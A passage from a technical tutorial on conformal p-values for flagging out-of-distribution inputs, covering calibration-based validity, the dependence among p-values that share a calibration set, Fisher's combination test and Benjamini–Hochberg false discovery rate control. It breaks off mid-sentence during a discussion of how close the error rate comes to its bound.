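# Conformal p-values for flagging individual out-of-distribution inputs

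## What a conformal p-value says about one input

A conformal p-value is a number between 0 and 1 that ranks a new input among a set of reference inputs by how unusual it looks. A small value is evidence that the new input did not come from the same probability distribution as the reference inputs. Inputs from other distributions are also called out-of-distribution inputs, anomalies, novelties or outliers, while inputs from the reference distribution are called inliers. The method makes no assumption about the shape of the reference distribution, and it works with any program that scores how unusual an input is.

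When a deployed model classifies medical scans, for example, the scans arrive without labels, so the operator cannot check the model's answers as they come out. But the operator can run a detector, a second program that looks for scans unlike the reference data, and such detectors are easy to find. An isolation forest cuts the data at random and records how few cuts it takes to separate a point from the rest. A nearest-neighbour detector averages the distance from a point to its k nearest neighbours.

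Ishimtsev, Bernstein and colleagues (2017) point out in *Conformal k-NN Anomaly Detector for Univariate Data Streams* that nearest-neighbour scores have no natural scale, so a score of 3.7 may be routine in one dataset and extreme in another. Practitioners therefore often pick a threshold by intuition or from a plot. They then can't know how often that threshold will flag normal inputs, as Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026) observe in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*.

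### From a score to a p-value

The operator first splits a clean dataset, one that contains no outliers, into a training set and a calibration set. The operator fits the detector on the training set and uses the n inputs in the calibration set only for comparison.

The fitted detector gives each calibration input an outlier score, S₁ to Sₙ, with higher scores for stranger inputs. (The conformal literature calls this a nonconformity score.) When a new input arrives, the detector scores it as well, and the conformal p-value is

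p = (1 + number of calibration scores ≥ the new score) / (n + 1).

If four of n = 999 calibration scores are at least as high as the new one, p = (1 + 4)/1000 = 0.005. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2022) uses the opposite sign, with low scores for outliers, so the inequality in its formula points the other way.

An operator who tolerates an error rate α flags the input when p ≤ α. This is equivalent to setting a cutoff on the raw score, which is how *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) presents the method. The operator sorts the n calibration scores from lowest to highest, uses the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the cutoff, and flags any input that scores above it. For n = 999 and α = 0.01, the cutoff is the 990th score.

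Bates and colleagues explain the formula by starting from the case where the operator knows the exact distribution of inlier scores. The probability that an inlier scores at least as high as the new input would then be a perfect p-value. In practice the distribution is unknown, so the formula estimates this probability from the calibration scores. Adding one to both the numerator and the denominator makes the estimate a valid p-value for any n, even a small one.

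### The rank argument

The guarantee depends on exchangeability. A list of random quantities is exchangeable if shuffling the list leaves its joint distribution unchanged. In *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction*, Shafer and Vovk (2007) explain this as meaning that, given any N values, all N! orders in which they might have appeared are equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a finite pool, even though each of those draws affects the next.

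Suppose the new input is an inlier, exchangeable with the n calibration inputs. Because the operator fitted the detector on separate data, the scores of all n + 1 inputs are exchangeable too. The data are split because a detector trained on the calibration inputs would tend to score them as more ordinary than fresh inliers, which would make the fresh inliers' p-values too small.

Take first the case in which no two scores are equal, and line up the n + 1 scores from highest to lowest. Since every ordering is equally likely, the new score has the same chance, 1/(n + 1), of standing in each position. If it stands in position k, then k − 1 calibration scores lie above it and p = k/(n + 1). So p takes the values 1/(n + 1), 2/(n + 1), and so on up to 1, each with the same probability. The number of these values at or below a threshold t is t(n + 1), rounded down, and therefore

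P(p ≤ t) = ⌊t(n + 1)⌋ / (n + 1) ≤ t.

This inequality, called marginal validity, means that an inlier gets a p-value of at most t with probability at most t. The probability is "marginal" because it averages over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn, so it can exceed t for a particular set. The effect of rounding depends on n. With 999 calibration points, exactly 1% of inliers get p ≤ 0.01 on average. With 50 points, an average of only 2 in 51 inliers, or 3.9%, get p ≤ 0.05.

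When scores tie, the p-value is no longer uniformly distributed, but its probability of being at most t is still at most t. To see this, suppose we compute, for each of the n + 1 inputs, the share of all n + 1 scores that are at least as high as its own, and collect the inputs whose share is at most t. At most t(n + 1) scores are at least as high as the lowest score in this collection. Every member has such a score, so the collection has at most t(n + 1) members. By exchangeability, every input is equally likely to be in the collection, so the new input is in it with probability at most t. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, prove the same result using sorted scores.

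Ties raise the p-value because the formula counts every calibration score equal to the new input's score. This makes the test cautious, sometimes extremely so. A detector that gave every input the same score would always produce p = 1. Laxhammar and Falkman, in *Online Detection of Anomalous Sub-trajectories*, avoid this by multiplying the number of tied scores, including the new one, by a random number between 0 and 1. As a result, the same input can get a different p-value on a second run.

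The 1 added to both the numerator and the denominator counts the new input itself, which is one of the n + 1 inputs being compared and has a score at least as high as its own. Without the added 1, any inlier that scored higher than every calibration point would get p = 0, and the operator would flag it at every threshold. With 99 calibration points, this would happen to one inlier in a hundred.

Because of the same correction, a p-value computed from n calibration points can't be lower than 1/(n + 1). With 99 calibration points, even pure noise gets a p-value of at least 0.01, which is also what an inlier gets if it scores just above every calibration point. An operator who wants to flag inputs at p ≤ 0.001 needs at least 999 calibration points, no matter how good the detector is.

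### Misreadings, and the role of the detector

In a stream with no outliers, about five inputs in every thousand will still get p ≤ 0.005 when n = 999. A p-value of 0.005 therefore does not mean that the input has a 99.5% chance of being an outlier. To calculate that chance, the operator would also have to know how common outliers are and how they tend to score, and a clean calibration set contains no information about either.

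The literature sometimes encourages this confusion. Ishimtsev and colleagues define the confidence that an observation is anomalous as one minus its p-value. Laxhammar and Falkman equate the p-value with the probability of a false alarm. This is closer but still imprecise, because the threshold chosen beforehand bounds that probability, not the p-value computed afterwards. Shafer and Vovk explain that a 95% confidence level is a full probability only before the data are seen, and that it belongs to the method rather than to any one result. Someone willing to offer odds of 19 to 1 beforehand may want to withdraw the offer after seeing the data.

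The p-value tests whether the input came from the reference distribution, not whether the deployed model errs on it. A classifier that is right on 90% of reference inputs is wrong on 10% of inliers, and nothing in the construction of the p-value makes it low for those inliers. A model can also be right on inputs from a different distribution. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* gives the example of a vision system whose developer collects calibration images in the morning and deploys it in the afternoon, when the light has changed. A sensitive detector would be right to flag the afternoon images because their distribution is different, yet the model might handle all of them correctly.

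The rank argument requires only that the detector score all n + 1 inputs by the same rule, so even a bad detector gives valid p-values. If the scores were random numbers, the rule p ≤ 0.01 would flag 1% of inliers and 1% of outliers. A good detector scores most outliers above nearly all the calibration inputs, so the rule flags a larger share of outliers and the same share of inliers. Shafer and Vovk write that for conformal methods in general, any score gives valid results under exchangeability, but how informative those results are depends on the score and the data. A large p-value also doesn't show that an input is normal. The detector may not respond to what is odd about it, and Laxhammar and Falkman warn that a poorly chosen score can miss subtle but important anomalies.

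### Origins

The p-value comes from conformal prediction, which uses it to predict labels. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and Glenn Shafer set out the method at length in their 2005 book *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World*. Given an input whose label is unknown, the method computes a p-value for the input paired with each possible label and keeps the labels whose p-values are not too small. The resulting set contains the true label with a probability the user chooses. The method rests on the same idea as the classical permutation test, which compares the data with reshuffled versions of themselves, and Angelopoulos and colleagues derive the outlier p-value directly from such a test.

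Anomaly detection drops the labels and keeps the p-value. Laxhammar and Falkman (2011), in *Sequential Conformal Anomaly Detection in trajectories based on Hausdorff distance*, built a detector of this kind for the paths of moving objects. (Adams, Berman and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection for Functional Data with Elastic Distance Metrics*, credit a 2014 work by Laxhammar, but the 2011 paper already has a conformal anomaly detector with a calibrated false alarm rate.)

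The original algorithm pooled each new input with all the earlier ones, without splitting the data, and scored every member of the pool against the rest. With 1,000 earlier inputs, each new arrival requires 1,001 scores, each against a different reference sample, and a detector that needs training can require 1,001 rounds of it. *Inductive conformal anomaly detection for sequential detection of anomalous sub-trajectories* (Laxhammar and Falkman, 2015) proposed a version that needs less computation because it fits the detector once, on a fixed training set. This design is called "inductive" or "split". It uses data less efficiently, as Adams and colleagues note, because an input set aside for calibration cannot also help to train the detector. But repeated training is rarely practical for large neural networks, and Bates and colleagues analyse the split version.

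### Why a fixed threshold fails on a large batch

Flagging an input when p ≤ 0.01 is a sensible rule with a clear meaning for a single input, but when outliers are rare, most of the flags it raises across many inputs can be wrong. Suppose an operator applies it to 10,000 inputs, 50 of which are outliers, and the detector catches all 50. Each of the 9,950 inliers has a 1% chance of being flagged, so the operator should expect about 99.5 false flags, which is two thirds of the roughly 149.5 total. If the detector catches only 25 of the outliers, the share of wrong flags rises to about 80%.

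The share of flags that are false also depends on the number of outliers in the batch, which the operator does not know. With 500 outliers, all caught, the same rule produces about 95 false flags among 595, or 16%. With five outliers, all caught, it produces about 100 among 105, or 95%.

Lowering the threshold reduces false flags but makes outliers harder to catch. At p ≤ 0.001 the expected number of false flags in the original example falls to about ten, but with n = 999 the rule catches an outlier only if it outscores every calibration input. The standard way to avoid even one false flag is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the tolerated error probability by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false flag below 10%, it would set the threshold at 0.1/10,000 = 0.00001, and because of the floor on p-values, no input could reach that with fewer than 99,999 calibration points.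 Angelopoulos and colleagues show, for the closely related problem of prediction sets, that a conformal method that must avoid every error cannot do much better than this correction once the calibration set is large.

Most operators can accept some false flags in a batch, as long as most flags are worth following up. Bates and colleagues give the example of a bank transaction that a system marks as unusual, which someone may then have to review by hand and perhaps call the customer about. Hennhöfer and colleagues accordingly describe the relevant error rate as, roughly, the share of investigation effort that is wasted.

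To make this exact, let R be the number of inputs the procedure flags in a batch and V the number of inliers among them. The false discovery proportion (FDP) is

FDP = V / max(1, R),

where the maximum makes the proportion zero when the procedure flags nothing. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected value of the FDP over repeated draws of the calibration set and the batch. An operator who flags 40 inputs and later finds that 4 of them were inliers has an FDP of 0.1 for that batch. The FDR describes the procedure, so a procedure with an FDR of 0.1 can produce an FDP of 0.3 on one batch and zero on the next. In the example with 50 outliers the FDR is close to two thirds, although no inlier had more than a 1% chance of a flag.

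Power is the expected number of true outliers that the procedure flags, divided by m1, the number of outliers in the batch. The FDR alone is not enough to judge a procedure, since one that never flags anything has an FDR of zero and a power of zero. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the usual method for limiting the FDR, sets its cutoff using the p-values of the whole batch instead of fixing it in advance.

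## Why p-values that share a calibration set are dependent

The error rate of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure depends on how the p-values in a batch vary together. Conformal p-values are dependent because the operator ranks every input against the same n calibration scores. If those scores happen to be low, every input looks more unusual than it should, and all the p-values shrink. Angelopoulos and colleagues draw the calibration set as a staircase that converts scores into p-values, and low calibration scores shift this staircase for the whole batch.

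### One calibration set, many inputs

Suppose n = 99 and the operator flags inputs with p ≤ 0.05. An inlier is flagged when its score exceeds the fifth-highest calibration score. On average over calibration sets, 5% of inliers are flagged. In one set, though, the fifth-highest score might be low enough for 8% of all inliers to exceed it, and the operator would flag about 80 inliers in a batch of 1,000 instead of 50. With another set, the share might be 3%, or about 30 inliers. The operator can't tell which kind of set they have without knowing the true distribution of inlier scores.

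More generally, let t_k be the probability that a fresh inlier scores above the kth-highest calibration score. For a given calibration set, an inlier gets p ≤ k/(n + 1) with probability t_k. The average of t_k over all calibration sets is k/(n + 1), which is marginal validity again. Gazin, Blanchard and Roquain (2023), in *Transductive conformal inference with adaptive scores*, spell out what follows when the scores are independent draws from one continuous distribution. Given the calibration set, the inliers' p-values are independent draws from a common distribution, but that distribution is not exactly uniform, so the p-values are not exactly valid. Averaged over calibration sets they are valid, but no longer independent. (Adjusted p-values, a later topic, restore validity for most individual calibration sets at some cost in power.)

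Conformal p-values that share a calibration set are dependent in the same way as repeated tosses of one coin drawn from a bag of unevenly weighted coins. The tosses are independent given the coin, but to an observer who doesn't know which coin was drawn, an early run of heads makes further heads more likely. Similarly, a few surprisingly small p-values among known inliers suggest that the calibration scores are low, and that the next inlier's p-value will be small too. The dependence comes from reusing a fixed calibration set. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that p-values are independent in an online design that adds each input to the reference data before testing the next.

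### The joint law of the inliers' p-values

The dependence has an exact form that is the same for every dataset and detector. If a batch of m inliers is exchangeable with the n calibration inputs and no two scores are equal, all (n + m)! orderings of the scores are equally likely. The p-values depend only on the ordering, so their joint distribution depends only on n and m.

Two calibration scores (C) and two test scores (T) can be ordered in six equally likely patterns. A test score above both calibration scores has p = 1/3, one between them has p = 2/3, and one below both has p = 1.

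| Pattern, highest score first | The two p-values |
|---|---|
| T T C C | 1/3 and 1/3 |
| T C T C | 1/3 and 2/3 |
| T C C T | 1/3 and 1 |
| C T T C | 2/3 and 2/3 |
| C T C T | 2/3 and 1 |
| C C T T | 1 and 1 |

The two p-values agree in half of the patterns. Independent p-values with three equally likely values would agree only a third of the time.

*Conformal novelty detection for replicate point patterns with FDR or FWER control* (2025) proves the general version, that every sorted list of m p-values from the n + 1 possible values is equally likely. It also shows that the kth-smallest p-value follows a negative hypergeometric distribution, which here describes how many calibration scores lie above the kth-highest test score.

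Suppose the calibration set and the test batch each contain 999 inliers (n = m = 999). A test inlier gets the lowest possible p-value, 0.001, if it outscores the whole calibration set. The expected number of such inliers in the batch is about one with or without dependence, but dependence concentrates them in fewer batches, with more in each. The probability of at least one is 50%, because this happens whenever the highest of all 1,998 scores belongs to a test input. With independent p-values, it would be 63%. Five or more appear in 3.1% of batches, compared with about 0.4% under independence.

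Quantities with no convenient formula can be estimated by simulating the joint law of the p-values, which requires no data or detector. Each run draws n + m random numbers uniformly between 0 and 1, treats the first n as calibration scores and the rest as test scores, and computes the p-values. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (Song, Jin and Candès, 2026) describes this method and uses it to bound the share of false flags in a batch. Its version adds a random fraction to the count instead of 1, which makes each p-value exactly uniform. In a batch that also contains outliers, the same law describes the inliers' p-values, because an inlier's p-value does not depend on the scores of other test inputs.

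### The Pólya urn

Gazin and colleagues describe the joint law as a Pólya urn, a classical model of draws that reinforce themselves. The urn starts with n + 1 balls, one for each possible p-value. Someone draws a ball, records its value as the first inlier's p-value, and returns it together with a new ball of the same value. The next draw gives the second inlier's p-value, and so on. After i draws, a value that has come up M times has probability

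(1 + M) / (n + 1 + i)

of coming up next. The second inlier therefore repeats the first one's p-value with probability 2/(n + 2), and takes each other value with probability 1/(n + 2).

The urn model follows from the random ordering of the scores. The n calibration scores divide the number line into n + 1 cells, one for each possible p-value, and i earlier test scores divide it further into n + 1 + i gaps. A new inlier's score is equally likely to land in any gap. A cell that already holds M test scores contains M + 1 gaps, so the new score lands in that cell with probability (M + 1)/(n + 1 + i).

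A larger batch does not remove the effect of the early draws. With only one calibration score, every p-value is either 1/2 or 1, and the number of inliers with p = 1/2 is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to m. Even with a million inliers, the share with p = 1/2 could be almost anywhere between 0 and 1. With more calibration points the share varies less, but for fixed n it does not converge to its expected value as m grows. *Asymptotics for conformal inference* (2024) shows that the p-values in a batch spread out evenly between 0 and 1 when both n and m grow.

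### A correlation of 1/(n + 2)

Bates and colleagues prove that the p-values of any two inliers have correlation 1/(n + 2) when the scores are continuous. The correlation is the same after applying any non-constant function G to both p-values, such as the logarithm or an indicator of whether p ≤ 0.01. Their proof adds up the probabilities of all pairs of values, but the urn gives a shorter proof. The second draw picks one of the n + 1 original balls with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2), in which case the second p-value is independent of the first. It picks the added ball with probability 1/(n + 2), in which case the second p-value equals the first. A variable that copies another with probability c, and is otherwise an independent draw from the same distribution, has correlation c with it.

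With n = 999 the correlation is about 0.001, which looks negligible. But a batch of 10,000 inputs contains about 50 million pairs, and all the correlations have the same sign. For m inliers, Bates and colleagues obtain

Var[G(p₁) + … + G(pₘ)] = m · Var[G(p₁)] · (1 + (m − 1)/(n + 2)).

The last factor is about 1 + m/n, so the dependence matters unless the batch is much smaller than the calibration set. In the earlier example of a fixed threshold, with 9,950 inliers and n = 999, an average of 99.5 inliers have p ≤ 0.01. The standard deviation of this count would be about 10 if the p-values were independent, but the dependence multiplies the variance by about 11, which raises the standard deviation to about 33. Of two operators with equally good detectors, one could easily see 70 false flags and the other 130.

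The formula also shows that enlarging the batch improves estimates of average behaviour only up to a point. The mean of G over the batch has about the same variance as a mean over nm/(n + m) independent values, which Gazin and colleagues call an effective sample size. This is always smaller than n, so with 1,000 calibration points, a mean over even a million inputs is less precise than a mean over 1,000 independent ones.

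### How the dependence breaks Fisher's test

Sometimes an operator wants to know whether a batch contains any outliers at all, before asking which inputs they are. The null hypothesis is that all m inputs are inliers. Fisher's combination test, a standard method from the 1920s, adds up the evidence in the statistic

T = −2(log p₁ + … + log pₘ),

which is large when many p-values are small. If the p-values are independent and uniform, T has a chi-square distribution with 2m degrees of freedom, whose mean is 2m and whose variance is 4m. The test rejects the null hypothesis at level α when T reaches the 1 − α quantile of that distribution, written χ²(2m; 1 − α).

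Conformal p-values leave the mean of T close to 2m but multiply its variance by about 1 + γ, where γ = m/n. For large m, the 5% cutoff lies 1.645 standard deviations above the mean if the p-values are independent. With three test inputs per calibration point, γ = 3 and the true standard deviation is twice as large, so the cutoff lies only 0.82 standard deviations above the mean. A normal variable exceeds that point 20.5% of the time. Bates and colleagues prove that this is indeed the limit of the error rate when n and m grow in a fixed ratio. For general γ the limit is

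1 − Φ(z / √(1 + γ)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and z is its 1 − α quantile.

The 20.5% is an average over calibration sets that differ widely. For a particular set, the error rate tends to 1 − Φ(z + √γ·W), where W is a standard normal variable that summarises the luck of the calibration draw. With γ = 3, the unluckiest tenth of calibration sets have an error rate of at least 71.7%, while the luckiest tenth have one below 0.01%. An operator who tests a fresh batch every week against one of the unlucky sets would get a false alarm in most weeks. Evaluating both formulas at a nominal 5% shows how the problem grows with the batch:

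| Test inputs per calibration point (γ) | Average error rate | Error rate for the unluckiest tenth of calibration sets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.8% | at least 10.8% |
| 1 | 12.2% | at least 35.8% |
| 3 | 20.5% | at least 71.7% |
| 10 | 31.0% | at least 99.2% |

As γ grows, the average approaches 50%. A calibration set ten times the size of the batch nearly removes the average error, but an unlucky set still gives twice the nominal rate.

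The obvious repair is to divide T by √(1 + γ), but Bates and colleagues find this far too conservative, because it shrinks the mean of T along with its spread. Their corrected test keeps the mean where it is and stretches only the distance from the mean to the cutoff. It rejects the null hypothesis when

T ≥ 2m + √(1 + γ) · (χ²(2m; 1 − α) − 2m).

With n = 1,000, m = 3,000 and α = 5%, the uncorrected cutoff is about 6,181 and the corrected one is about 6,363. Dividing T by √(1 + γ) would be equivalent to raising the cutoff to about 12,363, even though the mean of T under the null hypothesis is only about 6,000. Bates and colleagues checked the corrected test in simulations with 100,000 calibration points and batches ranging from one eighth of that size to eight times that size.

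This correction fixes the average error rate. To keep the error at or below α for a share 1 − δ of calibration sets, a stricter version replaces √(1 + γ) with 1 + √γ·z_{1−δ}/z_{1−α}, where z_q is the q quantile of the standard normal distribution. In the example, with δ = 10%, the cutoff rises to about 6,426.

Both corrections are large-sample approximations. An operator with few calibration points can instead find the cutoff by simulating p-values from their joint distribution. *Powerful batch conformal prediction for classification* (2024) does this to predict the labels of a whole batch. Its algorithm works with any method of combining p-values, including Fisher's, and its guarantee holds at any sample size. The cutoff does not depend on the actual scores, so the operator can compute it once, before the batch arrives.

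A batch with a few outliers may still be acceptable. In *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition*, Vejling, Pandey and colleagues (2025) consider a hospital that wants to buy medical images from other hospitals. They test whether the share of outliers in each supplier's data exceeds a tolerated level. They extend the corrected Fisher test to this question, but the extended test is valid only in the limit of a large calibration set. For fewer than about 100 calibration points, they generally prefer tests with exact guarantees, such as one that counts the p-values above a chosen value. In an experiment on retinal images with 40 calibration images, 40 images from each of ten suppliers and a tolerated share of 10%, the counting test detected 81% of the suppliers that exceeded the tolerated share, and Fisher's test detected 76%.

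### Positive regression dependence

The dependence between conformal p-values invalidates Fisher's test, but the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still controls the false discovery rate because the p-values satisfy a condition called positive regression dependence on a subset (PRDS).

PRDS means, roughly, that a larger p-value for one inlier never makes large p-values elsewhere in the batch less likely. To make this exact, call a set A of p-value vectors increasing if, whenever A contains a vector, it also contains every vector whose entries are all at least as large. "At most ten inputs have p ≤ 0.01" describes an increasing set, since raising p-values cannot create an eleventh. The p-values are PRDS on the inliers if, for every inlier i and every increasing set A,

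P((p₁, …, pₘ) ∈ A | pᵢ = x) never decreases as x increases.

The vector includes the outliers' p-values, but we condition only on an inlier's p-value. The condition is much stronger than positive correlation between pairs, because it covers every increasing event involving the whole batch. Bates and colleagues note that it is usually hard to verify in applications, but they proved it for conformal p-values.

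Angelopoulos and colleagues give a short proof. Suppose input 1 is an inlier, and add its score to the n calibration scores to form a pool of n + 1. For every other input i, let Cᵢ be the number of pool scores at least as high as input i's score. The p-value p₁ gives the rank of input 1 within the pool. By exchangeability, this rank is uniform whatever the pool and the other test scores are, so p₁ is independent of all the Cᵢ.

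The next step recovers the other p-values. The real calibration set is the pool without input 1, so the count for input i is Cᵢ − 1 if input 1 scores at least as high as input i, and Cᵢ otherwise. Input 1 scores at least as high exactly when its rank, (n + 1)p₁, is no greater than Cᵢ. Therefore

pᵢ = (1 + Cᵢ − 1{Cᵢ ≥ (n + 1)p₁}) / (n + 1),

where 1{·} equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. Now hold the Cᵢ fixed and increase p₁. The indicator can only switch from 1 to 0, so each pᵢ either stays the same or rises by 1/(n + 1). No p-value falls, so a vector inside an increasing set stays inside it. Since p₁ is independent of the Cᵢ, conditioning on a larger p₁ does not change their distribution, and the PRDS property follows.

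For instance, let the pool be 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1, and let input 2 score 6. If input 1 is the 9, the calibration scores are 7, 5, 3 and 1, so p₁ = 1/5 and p₂ = 2/5. If input 1 is the 5, the calibration scores are 9, 7, 3 and 1, so p₁ = 3/5 and p₂ = 3/5. A larger p₁ means that input 1 has a lower score from the pool, which leaves higher scores in the calibration set and makes input 2 look more ordinary.

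Bates and colleagues prove their theorem for continuous scores, which rules out ties, and for inliers that are independent of each other and of the training and calibration data, though the outliers may depend on one another. They also prove the result for scores that can tie, using a p-value that breaks ties at random. *Smoothed Conformal Testing with Small Calibration Sets* (2026) also allows ties, and its proof assumes only that the calibration scores and an inlier's score are exchangeable given the other test scores.

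The result therefore does not require full independence. *On min-Storey estimators for multiple testing and conformal novelty detection* (2026) assumes that no scores tie and that, given the outliers' scores, the calibration and inlier scores are exchangeable with each other. This holds when the inliers and calibration inputs are drawn without replacement from one finite pool, but not when the batch is 200 consecutive frames from one video and each calibration frame comes from a different video. The batch frames are more like each other than like the calibration frames, so some orderings of the scores are more likely than others, even if each frame on its own is an inlier.

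## Screening many inputs with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure (BH) selects which inputs in a batch to flag, given their p-values and a target false discovery rate α. Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg introduced it in 1995 and proved that it keeps the false discovery rate at or below α when the p-values are independent. The guarantee also holds for conformal p-values, even though they are dependent.

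BH sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most αk/m. It then flags the k inputs with the smallest p-values. If no such k exists, it flags nothing.

Suppose a batch has ten inputs, n = 999 and α = 0.1, so the limits rise in steps of 0.01. (The last two columns belong to a second way of running the procedure.)

| k | kth-smallest p-value | Limit αk/m | Calibration scores at least as high | Estimated share of false flags |
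|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.02 | 3 | 0.020 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.03 | 11 | 0.040 |
| 4 | 0.031 | 0.04 | 30 | 0.078 |
| 5 | 0.048 | 0.05 | 47 | 0.096 |
| 6 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 209 | 0.350 |
| 7 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 369 | 0.529 |
| 8 | 0.52 | 0.08 | 519 | 0.650 |
| 9 | 0.74 | 0.09 | 739 | 0.822 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 899 | 0.900 |

The largest k that passes is 5, so BH flags five inputs. The Bonferroni correction, which compares every p-value with the first limit of 0.01, would flag only two.

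An input can be flagged even if its p-value exceeds its own limit. If the fourth p-value were 0.045, it would exceed its limit of 0.04, but BH would still flag all five inputs because the fifth p-value is within its limit of 0.05.

### Counting calibration scores

The operator can also run BH directly on the scores. Let C be the number of calibration scores at least as high as the kth-highest score in the batch. The kth-smallest p-value is then (1 + C)/(n + 1), and it is within its limit exactly when

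(m / (n + 1)) × (1 + C) / k ≤ α.

The left side estimates the share of false flags if the operator flags the top k inputs. An inlier scores above the threshold with probability about (1 + C)/(n + 1). If all m inputs were inliers, the expected number of false flags would be about m(1 + C)/(n + 1), and dividing by k gives their share of the flags. In the example, a threshold at the fifth-highest score gives 10 × 0.048 = 0.48 expected false flags, for an estimated share of 0.48/5 = 0.096. Including the sixth input would raise the estimate to 0.35.

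BH therefore uses the lowest score threshold at which this estimate is at most α. Marandon, Lei and colleagues (2022) write the procedure this way in *Adaptive Novelty Detection with False Discovery Rate Guarantee*. An algorithm by Mary and Roquain (2021), in *Semi-supervised multiple testing*, finds this threshold by starting below every score and moving up one score at a time until the estimate first falls to α or lower. Most of the computation is sorting n + m numbers, so the method is fast even for millions of inputs.

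### The cutoff depends on the batch

BH flags an input with p-value p only if p ≤ αR/m, where R is the total number of flags and m is the batch size. To flag that input, it must therefore flag at least a fraction p/α of the batch. With α = 0.1, an input with p = 0.048 is flagged only if BH flags at least 48% of the batch, but an input with p = 0.001 requires only 1%.

BH can therefore flag a p-value in one batch and not in another. If the operator adds ten ordinary inputs with large p-values to the example, the limits rise in steps of 0.005, and BH flags only the three inputs with p-values of 0.001, 0.004 and 0.012. If the ten extra inputs are instead clear outliers with p = 0.001, BH flags them and the original five, and the limit for the last flag rises to 0.075.

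This makes sense for a procedure that limits the share of false flags, since a batch with more flags can contain more false ones. But it means that obvious outliers allow more false flags among the less obvious inputs. An operator who follows up only the less obvious flags may find that far more than 10% are false.

Earlier, with a fixed cutoff of 0.01 on 10,000 inputs, about 16% of the flags were false when 500 of the inputs were outliers, and about 95% were false when five were. Suppose the detector gives every outlier an extremely small p-value and the calibration set is large enough that the lower limit it places on p-values doesn't matter. BH at α = 0.1 would then set the cutoff at roughly 0.0055 with 500 outliers, 0.00055 with 50, and 0.00006 with five. About a tenth of the flags would be false in all three cases, and the operator would not need to know how many outliers there were.

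### A proof from positive dependence

Let m0 = m − m1 be the number of inliers in the batch. BH satisfies

FDR ≤ α × m0/m,

which is α times the share of inliers. Benjamini and Yekutieli proved in 2001 that this holds for any valid p-values with the positive dependence called PRDS. Bates and colleagues obtained the bound for conformal p-values by combining this theorem with their proof that the p-values are PRDS.

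To see why the theorem holds, note that each flagged inlier adds 1/R to the false discovery proportion. It is enough to show that any inlier i adds at most α/m on average. BH flags i exactly when pᵢ ≤ αR/m, so the average contribution of i is the sum over k from 1 to m of

(1/k) × P(pᵢ ≤ αk/m and R = k).

Since pᵢ is valid, P(pᵢ ≤ αk/m) is at most αk/m, and the kth term is at most

(α/m) × P(R = k | pᵢ ≤ αk/m).

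If R were independent of pᵢ, these conditional probabilities would add up to at most 1 and the proof would be finished. But R does depend on pᵢ, so we write each of them as a difference:

P(R ≤ k | pᵢ ≤ αk/m) − P(R ≤ k − 1 | pᵢ ≤ αk/m).

Raising p-values can never add flags, so "R ≤ k − 1" is an increasing event and PRDS applies to it. Its conditional probability cannot rise when we tighten the condition from pᵢ ≤ αk/m to pᵢ ≤ α(k − 1)/m. The amount subtracted in the kth difference is therefore at least as large as the first term of the previous difference. This means the differences add up to at most the first term of the last one, which is a probability and so at most 1. Each inlier i then contributes at most α/m, and summing over the m0 inliers gives the bound.

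### A proof by raising the threshold

The counting form leads to a proof that does not use PRDS. The proof holds the outliers' scores fixed and pools the n calibration scores with the scores of the m0 inliers in the batch. It assumes that no scores tie and that the pooled scores are exchangeable given the outliers' scores. The threshold starts below every pooled score and rises past them one at a time.

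Suppose v inliers and c calibration scores remain above the threshold. By exchangeability, the next score to drop out is equally likely to be any of these v + c. The ratio v/(1 + c) therefore changes to (v − 1)/(1 + c) with probability v/(v + c), and to v/c with probability c/(v + c). Its expected new value is

v/(v + c) × [(v − 1)/(1 + c) + 1] = v/(1 + c),

the same as its current value. With v = 2 and c = 3, for example, the ratio is 0.5. It falls to 1/4 with probability 2/5 and rises to 2/3 with probability 3/5, which again averages 0.5. Once no calibration scores remain, the ratio can only fall.

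A quantity whose expected next value never exceeds its current value is called a supermartingale. If we stop the process by a rule that uses only what we have seen so far, the expected value at that moment is no higher than the starting value. Mary and Roquain's algorithm is such a rule, because it needs only the numbers of calibration and test scores still above the threshold. The ratio starts at m0/(n + 1), so if V inliers and C calibration scores are above the threshold when the algorithm stops,

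E[V / (1 + C)] ≤ m0 / (n + 1).

The algorithm stops with flags only when (m/(n + 1)) × (1 + C)/R ≤ α. Rearranging this gives

V/R ≤ (α(n + 1)/m) × V/(1 + C).

The left side is the false discovery proportion. Taking expectations on both sides gives FDR ≤ αm0/m.

Mary and Roquain use a supermartingale argument of this type, which they note Weinstein, Barber and Candès had used in 2017 in a different setting. The proof allows dependence between the inliers, as long as they remain exchangeable with the calibration data. In one simulation, Mary and Roquain made all the scores as negatively correlated as exchangeability permits. BH's false discovery rate slightly exceeded its target with exact p-values, computed from the true inlier distribution, but stayed within the target with conformal p-values.

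Without these proofs, a cautious operator might choose a less powerful method. The Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure is valid under any dependence, but it runs BH at α divided by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m. For ten inputs the divisor is about 2.9, and the procedure would flag two inputs in the example instead of five. For 10,000 inputs the divisor is about 9.8. The operator could also give each input its own part of the calibration set, which makes the p-values independent if the scores are. With 999 calibration points and ten inputs, each part would have only 99 points. Mary and Roquain found in simulations that both methods had much less power than BH with a shared calibration set.

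### How close the error rate comes to the bound

The false discovery rate can fall below αm0/m because conformal p-values move in steps of 1/(n + 1). Let a = α(n + 1)/m. Rounded down, a is the number of possible p-values within the first BH limit, α/m. For scores without ties, Mary and Roquain prove that

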